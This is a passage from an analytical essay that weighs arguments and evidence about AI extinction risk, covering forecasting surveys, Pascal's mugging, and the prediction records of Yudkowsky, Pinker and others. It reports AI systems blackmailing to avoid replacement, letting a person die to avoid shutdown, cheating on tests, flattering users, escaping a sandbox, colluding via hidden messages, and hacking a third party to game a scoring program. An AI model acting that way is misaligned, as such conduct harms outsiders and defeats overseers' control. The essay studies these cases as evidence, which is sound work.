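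For governments, Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that suit a range of risk estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. Better security at AI companies is an example, because it also protects against ordinary theft. They reject restrictions on AI development because they think these would probably increase the danger, but that is itself a confident forecast of the kind they consider unreliable. Yudkowsky's treaty would be worthwhile if the risk is high but would sacrifice a great deal for little benefit if it is low, so a rule favoring policies that suit every estimate can't settle whether the treaty is justified.

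### What forecasters said when they were paid to argue

The Forecasting Research Institute made the most elaborate attempt to get better probabilities. Its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 169 people, 89 of them superforecasters and most of the rest experts on particular risks. Over several months they made forecasts alone and then in teams, and they earned money for persuading one another. Since nobody can score a forecast of extinction, the institute rewarded people for predicting other forecasters' answers.

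The median AI expert gave a 3 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, against 0.38 percent for the median superforecaster. A quarter of the AI experts gave 12 percent or higher, and another quarter gave 0.25 percent or lower. The institute reported that few participants changed their minds. Narayanan and Kapoor read the reasons participants gave and found the sort of speculation that anyone might offer, with no quantitative model behind it. They also suspect that worried people are more likely to take up both forecasting and AI research, which would push the numbers up. Even so, they would trust the superforecasters over the AI experts if they had to choose.

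In 2023 the institute tried a smaller, more intensive format, an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. For eight weeks, 11 people who were worried about AI worked with 11 sceptics. By the end, the worried group's median probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 was about 20 percent and the sceptics' was about 0.1 percent, close to where they had started. The participants also looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and might narrow the gap, but the best one they found would have closed only about 5 percent of it. They disagreed much less about the next thousand years, over which both groups saw a substantial chance that AI would do humanity terrible harm. This suggests that much of their disagreement was about how fast things would happen and how well people would adapt.

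In the institute's June 2026 survey, the median estimate was an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The standard was demanding: an AI must outperform a professional in the top tenth in every mainly non-physical job. Assuming AGI arrives by then, the median year was 2050 for the experts and 2047 for the superforecasters. The panels and questions differ from those of 2022, so a direct comparison would be rough. Still, with only three years between the two groups' median dates, timelines are unlikely to be the main reason for the eightfold difference in extinction estimates. The groups more likely disagree about the probability of catastrophe after AGI arrives.

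### Whether worldviews explain the rest

Sigal Samuel, who trained in philosophy, writes in *The AI doomers are not making an argument. They're selling a worldview* that she can usually tell whether an argument or its rebuttal is better. But she flipped back and forth between the view of Yudkowsky and Soares and the view that AI is a normal technology like electricity, as people do with the drawing that looks like either a duck or a rabbit. She concluded that each side has a worldview, in which assumptions, ways of reading evidence, methods of prediction and values support one another. The institute's adversarial collaboration also traced part of the disagreement to views of the world that go well beyond AI.

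Bayes' rule shows why a worldview can survive so much discussion. Suppose a sceptic puts the probability of AI catastrophe at 0.1 percent and a worried person puts it at 20 percent. Both then see the same alarming result, which they agree is ten times as probable if catastrophe is coming as if it is not. The sceptic's estimate rises to about 1 percent and the worried person's to about 71 percent. The gap between them grows from about 20 percentage points to 70, and an observer might think that one of them was ignoring the facts, even though both responded to the evidence in the same way.

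But the title of Samuel's article claims too much. She herself calls many of the book's arguments "alarmingly compelling", and a worldview made of claims about causes is open to argument. The latest version of Truong and colleagues' study of Lex Fridman's podcast guests, from September 2026, compared optimistic and pessimistic conclusions from different speakers. On existential risk, 82 percent of the 9,182 pairs contradicted each other, compared with 37 percent on jobs and 26 percent on human relationships. The two sides of the existential risk debate differed mainly over forecasts and over what causes what. Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, for instance, agree that extinction would be unacceptable and agree about what AI can do at present. Disputes about values were more prominent on the subject of artificial companions.

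This evidence comes from one podcast, and the reasons people give in an interview may not be the ones that convinced them. If the pattern holds more widely, evidence could in principle reduce the remaining disagreement, even though eight weeks of conversation did not.

### Twenty percent and near-certainty

Alexander's probability of catastrophe is commonly reported as about 20 percent, or odds of 1 to 4. Yudkowsky's 99.5 percent is odds of 199 to 1. Moving from Alexander's figure to Yudkowsky's would take evidence about 800 times as probable if the danger is real as if it is imaginary. Moving from Alexander's figure down to the sceptics' 0.1 percent would take evidence about 250 times as probable if the danger is imaginary as if it is real. By this measure, Alexander's estimate is nearly as far from the sceptics' as from Yudkowsky's, though he is usually counted among the worried.

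He has read the same arguments as Yudkowsky for nearly two decades, so secret evidence can't explain why their estimates differ by a factor of 800. They disagree about how strongly training selects for the goals people want and whether there will be time to correct mistakes. Nothing in this dispute, including the counting argument, settles those two questions to within a factor of 800.

The possibility of error in a risk assessment is also a general reason to prefer a figure somewhere in the middle. Narayanan and Kapoor quote the philosopher Nick Bostrom's advice to allow for such errors. Suppose that Yudkowsky's argument makes catastrophe certain if it is sound, that it has a 10 percent chance of containing a serious flaw, and that the risk is 20 percent if it does. The overall risk is then 92 percent. To stay at 99.5 percent, he must think the chance of a serious flaw is less than 1 percent.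 A sceptic who puts the risk at 0.1 percent has the same problem. If she allows a 5 percent chance that she is wrong and the risk is really 20 percent, her estimate rises to about 1.1 percent, eleven times her original figure. The chance of a flaw is itself a guess, but very few people arguing about a technology nobody has built can justify putting it below 1 percent.

Even a moderate probability of catastrophe can support strong measures. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that a 10 percent chance of extinction over a few decades would make AI a top priority for society, if anyone could justify the figure. They also mention that Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, put her p(doom) at 15 percent and called herself a techno-optimist. At 99.5 percent there is almost no case against stopping, but at 20 percent the chance that a safe superintelligence would cure diseases is a strong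 reason to avoid a long delay. A government weighing that delay would want to know how quickly each year of research reduces the risk.

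## Whether it is a form of Pascal's wager

Some critics suspect that the case for stopping AI is persuasive only because the stakes are so large. They compare it to the seventeenth-century French mathematician Blaise Pascal's argument for believing in God.

Pascal's notes apparently contain four arguments of this kind, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal’s Wager*, and the name usually refers to the third. It compares choices by their expected value, which you find by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results. Suppose God exists with probability p and rewards believers with infinite happiness. Then

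expected value of believing = p × ∞ + (1 − p) × a finite amount = ∞

In Pascal's wager, believing in God has infinite expected value if the probability that God exists is above zero, so anyone who accepts the calculation doesn't need to ask how likely God is to exist. The usual objection is that some other god might give infinite happiness only to atheists. Belief and disbelief would then both have infinite expected value, and the calculation would no longer favour belief.

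### The mugger's offer

In 2007 Yudkowsky showed that finite stakes can cause the same problem. In *Pascal's Mugging*, a stranger threatens to use "magic powers from outside the Matrix" to kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people unless you hand over five dollars. Each extra arrow makes the number vastly larger. 3↑↑3 is about 7.6 trillion, and 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of exponents with about 7.6 trillion layers. On a common way of assigning priors, each extra bit needed to describe a hypothesis halves its probability. But 3↑↑↑↑3 takes only a few symbols to describe, so the threat grows far faster than its probability shrinks.

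Yudkowsky wrote that he would rather question his grasp of rationality than hand over the five dollars. He worried that an AI built to maximise expected value would pay, and would neglect the real Earth for the sake of absurd possibilities.

Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal’s mugging*, retold the puzzle with smaller numbers. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Pascal for his wallet and promises a magical reward. Pascal values the money in it at one happy day, and puts the chance that the man has such powers and will keep his word at 1 in 10 quadrillion, or 1 in 10^16. The mugger then offers 1,000 quadrillion extra happy days, or 10^18. Pascal's expected gain is

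10^18 × 1/10^16 − 1 = 99 happy days

and he hands over his wallet. If he had named a lower probability, the mugger could have raised the offer to match. Earlier in the dialogue, Pascal had resisted a more ordinary deal. He gave the man perhaps a 1 in 1,000 chance of repaying ten times the money, but a much lower chance of repaying 2,000 times, because he doubted that the man had that much. Had his doubts kept growing as fast as the promises, no offer would have tempted him.

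### The charge against arguments about AI

Critics who compare fear of extinction by AI to Pascal's wager claim that it persuades people only because the loss would be so enormous. They say a proponent who loses an argument about the probability can retreat to a lower one, because even a small probability multiplied by so large a loss is enough to justify concern. They add that no evidence could remove the concern, since no evidence brings a probability to zero.

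In *Pascal's Mugging and AI Safety*, the programmer Bram Cohen explains why paying the mugger is a mistake. If people gave con artists everything they asked for each time they claimed to be aliens in need, the con artists would soon take nearly everything the planet produces. Cohen would tell such a person that he is willing in principle to help an alien but wants evidence first, because he cannot give a real alien what he has already given an impostor. He then turns to people who say that AI will inevitably bring about armageddon. They may be wrong, but they are not relying on a tiny probability, since they call the disaster inevitable.

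The charge does apply to some longtermist calculations. Ozy Brennan, who thinks the danger from AI is real, criticises one of them in *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager*. Some people have argued that the future will contain septillions of sentient beings, so even a 1 in 1 sextillion chance of improving it matters more than anything else. A septillion is 10^24 and a sextillion is 10^21, so with one septillion beings, the expected number helped is 1,000. If someone then guesses that the future population will be a million times larger, that number rises to a billion, although nobody has learned anything about how to help. Brennan thinks people can reason passably about a chance of 1 in 100, or even 1 in 10,000, but at 1 in a billion they only confuse themselves and can't even tell whether an action is more likely to help the future or to harm it.

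*Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, a dialogue modelled on Bostrom's, makes this problem harder to dismiss. A stranger in a pub wants Pascal to buy him a pint. He appeals to plausible facts about humanity's long future and to the tiny chance that everyday actions affect it. His argument doesn't depend on magic, so a longtermist can't answer him by saying that magic does not exist.

Watkins accuses Yudkowsky of thinking this way in his early work, where the welfare of eight billion people counted for little beside that of 10^87 future digital minds. Watkins is hostile to Yudkowsky, but Yudkowsky has said something similar himself. In a LessWrong discussion, he wrote that reducing the risk of extinction outweighs other charity because of the value of future galaxies, and he called the seven billion people then alive a "stupidly low number" to use. Astronomical stakes are therefore part of his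 moral outlook. It doesn't follow that his forecast depends on them, or that someone must accept them to take the forecast seriously.

### Yudkowsky's replies

In *The Pascal's Wager Fallacy Fallacy*, an essay from March 2009, Yudkowsky complained that when people hear an argument involving a large payoff, they assume it must share the flaws of Pascal's wager. He thought the wager fails because the Christian God has a negligible prior probability and because other, equally improbable gods offer the opposite payoffs, not because the prize is large. His example was again cryonics, which he thought had a reasonable chance of working, regardless of how many extra years of life it offered.

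A reader replied that it is fair to ask "Isn't that a form of Pascal's wager?" when an advocate has described a huge prize and given no probability. I agree, and an advocate can answer by defending a probability without mentioning the prize. Yudkowsky does this for AI. He concludes that catastrophe is close to certain, and none of the four steps of his argument depends on how many people might live in the future. He may be badly overconfident, but that would be a different mistake from Pascal's.

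The argument about AI does face something like the rival-god objection to Pascal's wager, because stopping the research could itself lead to extinction if humanity later needed a superintelligence to survive some other danger. But people can investigate which danger is more probable, whereas nobody can compare the odds of a god who rewards belief with those of a god who punishes it.

Yudkowsky's 2013 essay *Pascal’s Muggle* describes the opposite mistake. Someone might reject the mugger by saying that hardly anyone can ever affect a vast number of people, so the prior probability of being able to save N people is about 1 in N. Yudkowsky calls this a leverage penalty and credits the idea to Robin Hanson. In his story, a mugger promises a man that he will save a googolplex of lives (1 followed by 10^100 zeros). When the man refuses, the mugger tears a burning hole in the sky. The man still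 refuses, because no human brain could take in enough evidence to overcome a prior of one in a googolplex. Later a colleague shows him simple equations that fit all the data on dark energy. He rejects them too, because if they were true, humanity could have a googolplex of descendants, and people alive now could affect them all.

A flat refusal to believe in large stakes is therefore as immune to evidence as the wager. Yudkowsky thinks the difficulty disappears for stakes no larger than the known universe. He very roughly estimates that the future could contain 10^80 centuries of life, and that the leverage penalty for belonging to the small group of early humans who decide its fate is about 10^−68. That is about as improbable as correctly guessing 226 coin tosses in a row, but the evidence of our senses that we live on Earth at this time easily outweighs it. He also says he regrets inventing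 the term "Pascal's mugging", because people now use it for any appeal with high stakes, even when the probability is high.

### Eight billion people are enough

If the probability of extinction is 10 percent, the expected number of deaths among people now alive is

0.10 × 8 billion = 800 million

and a measure that lowered the risk to 9 percent would save 80 million lives in expectation. No future generations enter the sum. Nor is 10 percent a strange probability to act on. As *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* points out, people routinely insure themselves or take precautions against risks of one in a million, which is 100,000 times smaller. The same post contrasts such risks with a 10^−20 chance of saving 10^40 lives. On paper that chance is worth as much as saving 10^20 lives for certain, but few people would treat the two as equal.

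Evidence can also defeat this version of the argument. If researchers learned something that lowered the probability from 10 percent to one in a billion, the expected number of deaths would fall to eight. Anyone who still wanted to rank AI as humanity's top problem would then have to count future generations again, and the critics' charge would be fair. Whether anyone can justify 10 percent is a separate question about priors.

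Leaving out future generations also weakens the case for a long halt. About 60 million people die each year. Suppose a superintelligence could be ready now and, if safe, would prevent a fifth of those deaths, or 12 million a year. A ten-year halt that lowered the risk from 10 to 9 percent would save 80 million lives in expectation. But it would also give up a 90 percent chance of preventing 120 million deaths, an expected loss of about 108 million lives. A halt that lowered the risk to 5 percent would save 400 million, far more than the delay would lose. Someone who counts 10^80 centuries of future life can ignore the deaths from delay, so the case for a long halt depends on which version of the argument a proponent is using.

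The philosopher Richard Chappell argues in *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* (January 2026) that people who confidently dismiss AI risk must either be sure that it is negligible or think we should ignore it even though it isn't. He finds both positions unreasonable. His argument is a good reason to fund research and precautions, but a worldwide ban needs more support than a non-negligible probability of catastrophe.

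### The chance of preventing it

A high probability of catastrophe doesn't show that anyone can do much about it. Thornley (2026), in *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high*, imagines that God will toss a coin at the end of time and send everyone to heaven or to hell. A stranger in an alley offers to fix the toss in return for your wallet. The chance of hell is 50 percent, yet this is plainly a mugging, because the stranger almost certainly can't affect the coin. The quantity that matters to a donor is

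expected lives saved = lives at stake × reduction in the probability of catastrophe

If someone thinks catastrophe is 99.5 percent likely because no way of preventing it seems to work, they may have less reason to donate than someone who thinks it is 20 percent likely.

Thornley thinks individuals have a reasonable chance of making a difference, because the outcome is still open and his readers are at most about four acquaintances away from presidents and the heads of AI companies. These connections are weak evidence, because the same readers have them on every other issue and rarely change national policy.

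A commenter on the LessWrong version of the post gives a better reason, which is that many tiny contributions can add up. Suppose 10,000 people who spend their careers on the problem would together lower the risk by one percentage point. They would save 80 million lives in expectation, an average of 8,000 per person, although each would lower the risk by an average of only one in a million. If it is worthwhile for all 10,000 to do this, the small size of each person's share is no objection. The Effective Altruism Forum's wiki entry *Pascal's mugging* makes a similar comparison with voting. But the reply assumes that the group succeeds, and one more person may add much less than the average.

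Another commenter thinks the argument is usually about what society should do. A government that can regulate chips and companies has more influence over the outcome than a donor does, so a high p(doom) is a better reason for a government to look for effective measures than for one person to change career.

Efforts to help can also make things worse. A reader of Thornley's post noted that most people in the field think some respected projects increase the danger, though they disagree about which ones. OpenAI's founders said in 2015 that they wanted to make advanced AI safe and beneficial, but many safety researchers now blame the company for speeding up the race to build it. Someone who donated to OpenAI then may have made catastrophe more likely.

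In the same discussion where he mentioned future galaxies, Yudkowsky said he would disown any argument for his institute that gave the whole project less than a 1 in 2,000 chance of saving the world, because he does not take on long projects at such odds. He was responding to reports of a talk in which one of the institute's supporters gave an 80 percent chance that someone eventually builds AI, an 80 percent chance that it kills everyone without safeguards, a 40 percent chance that people manage the safeguards, and a 30 percent chance that current work is the reason. These multiply to about 8 percent, which Yudkowsky considered a sensible basis for action, like the odds of an internet startup. His opponent answered that the last figure has to be the chance that everyone dies if the institute goes unfunded and survives if it is funded. That is the right test for a donor, and 30 percent is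 a very high estimate for that chance.

### Karnofsky's objection to rough estimates

Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticized figures such as 8,000 lives per career in GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011). He accepted the aim of doing as much good as possible but objected to choosing a charity by a formula whose inputs are mostly guesses. He argued that a donor should combine the resulting estimate with a prior about how much good donations usually do, and give the estimate less weight the shakier it is. When he posted the essay on LessWrong, he offered this as a solution to Pascal's mugging.

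If both the prior and the error in the estimate follow a bell curve, the rule is

adjusted estimate = (prior ÷ s² + estimate ÷ e²) ÷ (1 ÷ s² + 1 ÷ e²)

where s is the spread of the prior and e is the typical error in the estimate. Suppose a donor expects a gift of a certain size to save one life, with a spread of one. A careful study says that a particular charity would save five, with a typical error of half a life. Her adjusted estimate is 4.2. Someone else guesses that another charity would save 1,000, but the guess could easily be wrong by 1,000. Her adjusted estimate for that charity is 1.001. If the guess and its error both rise to a million, the result is even closer to one, so a mugger who raises his offer without adding evidence weakens his own case.

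Chappell welcomed this argument on his blog in *Error adjusted expected value* (2011). He had long doubted that a rough guess at the probability of disaster from some frightening future technology should count as much as a well-established probability of an asteroid strike, even if the two numbers were equal.

However, this result depends on the bell curve, which makes it practically impossible for one gift to do a thousand times as much good as usual. Some efforts have done that much good, and the standard example is the eradication of smallpox. If the donor's prior allows for rare, enormous successes, the rough estimate of 1,000 should lead her to raise her own estimate further, though still not to 1,000.

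In May 2012 Karnofsky applied his standards to Yudkowsky's institute in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute*. He declined to recommend it to donors, doubted that its staff had shown they could do what they proposed, and rejected the fallback argument that even a small chance of success would justify the money. He also thought they had neglected "tool" AI, which would work like Google Maps, calculating and displaying a route that the driver can choose whether to follow. The reviewer in The Argument raised much the same objection to Yudkowsky and Soares's book thirteen years later.

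By 2016 Karnofsky had changed his mind about the importance of the risk, and Open Philanthropy, which he then led, had made it a priority. It also funded MIRI, as the institute was now called, despite strong reservations about its research. He put the chance of transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did, at 10 percent or more within twenty years. This position was consistent with his 2011 argument, because he now thought the probability was substantial and moderately well supported. But the 10 percent was only for the arrival of such AI. His view of how likely it was to end in catastrophe still rested largely on judgment.

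## What each side predicted and what has happened

An estimate based on judgement deserves more trust when the person who made it has judged similar questions well. Yudkowsky, his allies and his critics have all made predictions about technology that people can now check. Most of these are about how fast AI would improve, and few are about what an AI more capable than people would do, so even a perfect record would leave much of Yudkowsky's argument untested.

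### Nanotechnology by 2010

In *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022), Ben Garfinkel, who has also written about AI risk, collected forecasts that he thought Yudkowsky had made with too much confidence. Yudkowsky had recently begun to say that misaligned AI was virtually certain to kill everyone, and Garfinkel worried that newcomers were adopting this view because Yudkowsky held it. Garfinkel put the chance of an existential catastrophe from misaligned AI this century at a low to middle single-digit percentage, which he still called extremely high.

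In 1999, when he was about twenty, Yudkowsky guessed that molecular nanotechnology would arrive no later than 2010. He thought it could destroy the planet and that someone would almost certainly misuse it. The only escape he saw was to build a superintelligence first. Garfinkel understands that this was a large part of the reason for founding the institute that became MIRI. In another statement from 1999, Yudkowsky put nanotechnological war before 2015 and the arrival of a self-improving AI in 2020.

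In 2001 the institute expected an AI of its own design to surpass people between 2005 and 2020, "probably around 2008 or 2010". In the same passage, it called this only a guess that depended heavily on funding. It was also developing Flare, a programming language it expected to solve problems that no other language realistically could. Garfinkel had not evaluated this technical work, but he had the impression that it had been of little use to anyone who built AI afterward.

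A defender replied that this was like digging up someone's school essays. Yudkowsky says on his website that readers should treat anything he wrote in 2001 or earlier as the work of a different person with the same name. Another reader answered that disowning a prediction doesn't remove it from a forecaster's record. Garfinkel added that very few twenty-year-olds decide that a new technology will soon kill everyone and then spend years running an organisation to prevent it. The old forecast also closely resembles the one Yudkowsky makes now. These are good reasons to count it, but how much it should count depends on whether he still reasons the way he did then.

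Garfinkel warned that he had picked bad predictions on purpose. A critic who looks for failures will probably find some even in a good record, since a well-calibrated forecaster who makes 20 predictions with 90 percent confidence should expect two of them to fail. Two failures would look much worse if she had made only two such predictions. The chance of both failing is 1 percent for a well-calibrated forecaster and 25 percent for someone who is right half the time. To know which case is closer to Yudkowsky's, we would need a full list of his predictions and his confidence in each, which Garfinkel did not try to compile.

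Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, thought the exercise misguided. He argued that anyone who does original work will have a mixed record, while cautious people look reliable because they have made no large claims. He preferred to take Yudkowsky's worldview seriously but discount his confidence, perhaps by half. Garfinkel agreed that Yudkowsky was unusually original but denied that this made his probabilities reliable, just as the first person to suspect that Covid came from a laboratory is not necessarily the best judge of whether it did.

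Originality is a good reason to study Yudkowsky's argument, but giving a figure of 99.5 percent also requires good calibration. Another researcher in the discussion showed how much the figure can matter. If AI has a 99.99 percent chance of killing everyone, preventing extinction from another cause makes a lasting difference in only one future out of 10,000, compared with half of futures if the chance is 50 percent.

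Garfinkel later said he would either drop his advice about how far to defer to Yudkowsky or defend it properly, since he had hardly weighed the failures against Yudkowsky's long study of the subject. He would also explain that he had used the examples that came to mind after reading old papers and mailing lists. He thought he might remove the item on "coherence arguments", which use a theorem about rational choice to draw conclusions about how a capable AI will behave. Readers had shown him a more favourable interpretation of what Yudkowsky meant by them. He still believed that the record shows a substantial bias towards dramatic and overconfident predictions.

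### A brain in a box in a basement

The later forecasts are more informative, because Yudkowsky has not disowned them. In 2008 he debated the future of AI with Robin Hanson. He borrowed the phrase "a brain in a box in a basement" to describe what he expected. A small team would have some deep insights and write an AI that could reprogram itself, and an intelligence explosion would soon follow. The team would not need much computing power. Yudkowsky pointed out that a person's genetic information fits into less than a gigabyte, and that a small difference in brain design seems to separate people from chimpanzees. Hanson asked whether he really meant that the economy might grow by twenty orders of magnitude in a week. Yudkowsky said that this sounded wrong except for the final stage, after the AI had nanotechnology, and that it might take some years to reach the critical point.

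AI has not developed that way so far. Large companies trained language models on huge amounts of text, in data centres that cost billions of dollars, and released one version after another. Hanson was right to argue that Yudkowsky underrated computing power and "content", meaning data. But he did not foresee language models either. He praised Cyc, a project to give computers common sense by entering facts and rules by hand. Garfinkel calls Cyc a clear dead end.

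Some of Yudkowsky's defenders still expect a sudden jump once AI can do AI research by itself, and nothing that has happened rules that out. But anyone who was confident in 2008 that the jump would come from a small project in a basement now has a reason to be less confident in the reasoning behind that prediction.

Barnett and colleagues charge that Yudkowsky and Soares did not foresee friendly chatbots. A 2013 LessWrong essay by Rob Bensinger, a longtime MIRI writer, partly answers this charge. *The genie knows, but doesn't care* argued that a superintelligence would understand perfectly well what its makers meant and might still not do it. So MIRI's circle did not invent the distinction between understanding people and caring about them to explain away helpful chatbots. But the essay shows only that such chatbots are compatible with the theory, not that anyone at MIRI expected them. People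 who had expected training to work fairly well gave such chatbots a higher probability, and they deserve some credit for it.

One later forecast went in Yudkowsky's favour. In 2021 he and Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who expects smoother progress, discussed whether an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Yudkowsky gave it at least a 16 percent chance and Christiano about 8 percent. In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind announced systems that had reached the gold-medal score. Yudkowsky had given this result at least twice the probability Christiano had, so anyone who had trusted the two equally about the pace of AI should have shifted to odds of about 2 to 1 on Yudkowsky.

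That is a modest gain, because both men had thought a gold medal unlikely. Christiano had given only a 4 percent chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem, and neither system solved it. The question was about ability, so the answer is not evidence about what an AI would want.

### Pinker's doubts about language models

Critics have track records too. In September 2026 Scott Alexander challenged Steven Pinker to a public debate about AI. Pinker (2026) declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* and set out his arguments there. He accepted that AI is dangerous but thought that "doomerism" might be counterproductive. He argued that people who fear superintelligence treat intelligence as a quantity of power and extrapolate from animals to people to an all-knowing machine. In his view, any intelligent system is a mechanism that solves some problems well and others badly, and it can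 learn about the world only through observation and experiment.

Alexander replied by listing Pinker's earlier doubts. By his account, Pinker began to question in 2019, around the time of GPT-2, whether language models would become more intelligent than they already were. In 2022 Alexander and Pinker took part in an email exchange about GPT-3. Aaronson (2022), in *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling*, recalled that Pinker's side was more impressed by the model's blunders, while he and Alexander were more impressed by its abilities.

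The psychologist Gary Marcus had noticed that GPT-2 and GPT-3 could not answer questions such as how many trophies are on a table if someone puts two there and then adds another. Alexander expected larger models to stop making such mistakes, while Pinker guessed that they would not. GPT-4 answered these questions correctly. In 2023 Pinker noted that the models of the time could not work out that someone alive in the morning and the evening was also alive in the afternoon, and wrote, "I doubt it will improve exponentially".

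Whether AI has improved exponentially depends on the measure. Epoch AI, a research group, combines many tests into one index. The best score rose from about 126 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and the rise has been roughly linear since 2024. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of the tasks a model can complete half the time, where length is the time a skilled person would need. That length rose from about 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 to about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. On this measure Pinker was wrong, since the increase was about 200 times in three years.

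Pinker has admitted part of this. The Chinese technology site IT之家, relaying an article in The Decoder, reports that he said he had underestimated how capable language models would become and had not expected companies to release them so recklessly. He also said it was ironic that many of the people driving the race had long warned about its dangers.

Alexander also argues that each numbered GPT has been better than the last, so GPT-7, GPT-8 and GPT-9 should be better still. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because OpenAI decides which model gets the next number and is unlikely to give it to a worse one. The trophy question is a better test because a critic chose it.

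To show that minds can be ranked, Alexander cites a study by Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, in which a single factor explained about 80 percent of the variation in language models' scores on tests ranging from grammar to programming. He also cites a 2017 joke paper led by Garfinkel, which gives a mock proof that no machine could ever be larger than a human because things can be big in some ways and small in others, even though a cruise ship is clearly bigger than a person.

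Pinker's failed forecasts count against his judgement on the first step of Yudkowsky's argument, whether AI can far exceed human ability. They don't refute Pinker's point that knowledge requires observation and experiment, which MIRI partly concedes. They are also weak evidence about what goals a more capable AI would have. Pinker's main objection there is that people who predict doom confuse intelligence with a drive to dominate.

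Pinker continued the argument in November in a much longer essay on the difference between AI safety and AI doom. In *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, a commentary in the novelist's voice, Robbins (2026) observes that both men think AI is dangerous and want governments to regulate it but not ban it. Robbins gives Alexander's probability that AI will kill everyone as 25 to 30 percent, and quotes Pinker calling such numbers "moods with decimal points." IT之家 had given Alexander's figure as 20 percent in June. If he raised it because of what happened over the summer, he did what a forecaster should, but nobody can check whether he raised it by the right amount.

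### Six kinds of misbehaviour

Yudkowsky's second step, that training gives AI systems goals nobody intended, is harder to score than progress on tests. In the online supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares support it with six kinds of misbehaviour:

- In tests before its release in 2025, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 blackmailed a fictional engineer who was about to replace it. In other tests, an early version tried to write self-copying programs and left messages for later copies of itself.
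- In another scenario that Anthropic invented, models from several companies let a person die so that they could avoid being shut down.
- Claude 3.7 Sonnet regularly cheated on coding tasks.
- Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, made wildly antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler".
- ChatGPT became extremely flattering after an update.
- Chatbots drove some users to delusion, psychosis or suicide.

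Yudkowsky and Soares think this is what we should expect if AI systems had "alien drives" that mostly, but not entirely, coincide with helpfulness. Barnett and colleagues answer that every item on the list is distinctly human, since Hitler was a person and people also blackmail, cheat and flatter one another. They add that Yudkowsky and Soares seem to favour making humans more intelligent. They argue that anyone who would accept superintelligent humans should also accept superintelligent AIs that are morally similar to humans.

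That last step is too hasty. Someone who would blackmail a colleague, or let him die, to keep a job is a bad candidate for unlimited power. A human tyrant also needs subjects to grow his food and fight his wars, while an AI that ran its own factories and power stations would not. If an AI's misbehaviour is humanlike, it is still dangerous, but it becomes easier to foresee and perhaps easier to correct, which weakens Yudkowsky's claim that an AI's eventual goals are practically impossible to predict.

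Another, more mundane explanation is that the developers made a mistake and the behaviour stops when they correct it. OpenAI attributed ChatGPT's flattery partly to a new training signal based on users' approval and withdrew the update within days. xAI said a faulty update had caused Grok's outburst by leading the chatbot to echo users' extremist posts.

### The attack on Hugging Face

Barnett and colleagues published their answer in November 2025. A more serious case, this time not staged, followed in July 2026. OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could hack, in what it believed was a closed environment, when they got out and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. According to METR's report that August, about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and about 700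 of them joined the attack.

Singal adds in *How To Navigate The Increasingly Unhinged AI-Commentary Cacophony* that the agents also hacked OpenAI's own infrastructure, and that OpenAI noticed nothing until Hugging Face got in touch. OpenAI's technical report dates the attack to 11–13 July. The company concluded on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible.

The agents' motive matters to the dispute. In *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won't Kill Us All*, Mounk says they went to the internet for solutions and hints. METR found that they seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the test's scoring program worked, rather than to steal the answers. On either account, they harmed an outside company while trying to get a better result on a test.

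This counts against Pinker's suggestion that danger requires a drive to dominate. The agents attacked a third party because it helped with something else, and they gave no sign of wanting to rule anyone. Yudkowsky's third step describes the same pattern on a vastly larger scale. But Pinker was right about the kind of danger. IT之家 reports that he takes seriously the risks of bioterrorism, cyberattacks and AI agents with too few restraints.

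Barnett and colleagues' predictions also had mixed results. They had written that the most plausible future risks were those with precedents in existing systems, such as flattery and reward hacking (getting a high score in a way the designers didn't intend). An attack aimed at understanding a scoring program fits that description well. They had also expected people to notice and correct problems while AI was still too weak to take over. OpenAI did pause some of its training and tighten its controls, but an outsider had to raise the alarm, and on 20 September an agent in a training run got past its internet restrictions. OpenAI then paused more of its work and later shelved the release of its newest model.

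Yudkowsky and Soares expect AI agents to collude with one another against humans, whereas Kraus hoped that other agents would help restrain a rogue AI. About 500 of the 1,200 agents stayed out of the attack, but if any of them tried to warn OpenAI, they failed. This gives some support to Yudkowsky and Soares. But they also expect a dangerous AI to wait until it can win, and these agents acted early, left a huge trail of messages and got caught.

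Mounk asked Jerry Kaplan, an AI expert who teaches at Stanford, why the incident did not worry him more. Kaplan began by comparing extinction by AI to a landing by hostile aliens, and called it "a made-up risk" that people know mainly from science fiction. His answer shows that he thought the risk very unlikely to begin with, but it does not explain what the agents did. At the other extreme, Shapira's *Trump and the AI Safety Vibe Shift, With Robert Wright* includes a segment called "The End of 'Alignment by Default'". If alignment by default means that more capable systems will behave well without special effort, the incident is strong evidence against it, but much weaker evidence that special effort will fail.

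### Three explanations compared

The table gives rough estimates of how probable each observation would be under three explanations. "Alien goals" are lasting aims unlike anything people want, which happen to produce helpful behaviour in familiar situations. "Human-like goals" are motives that a model picks up from human writing. "Ordinary training faults" are mistakes in scoring or instructions that leave no lasting aim behind. The last two rows are additions to Yudkowsky and Soares's list of six, because a fair comparison has to include both an AI's good behaviour and its strangest behaviour.

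| Observation | Alien goals | Human-like goals | Ordinary training faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4's blackmail and messages to itself | Medium | High | Low |
| Models let a person die to avoid shutdown | Medium | Medium | Low |
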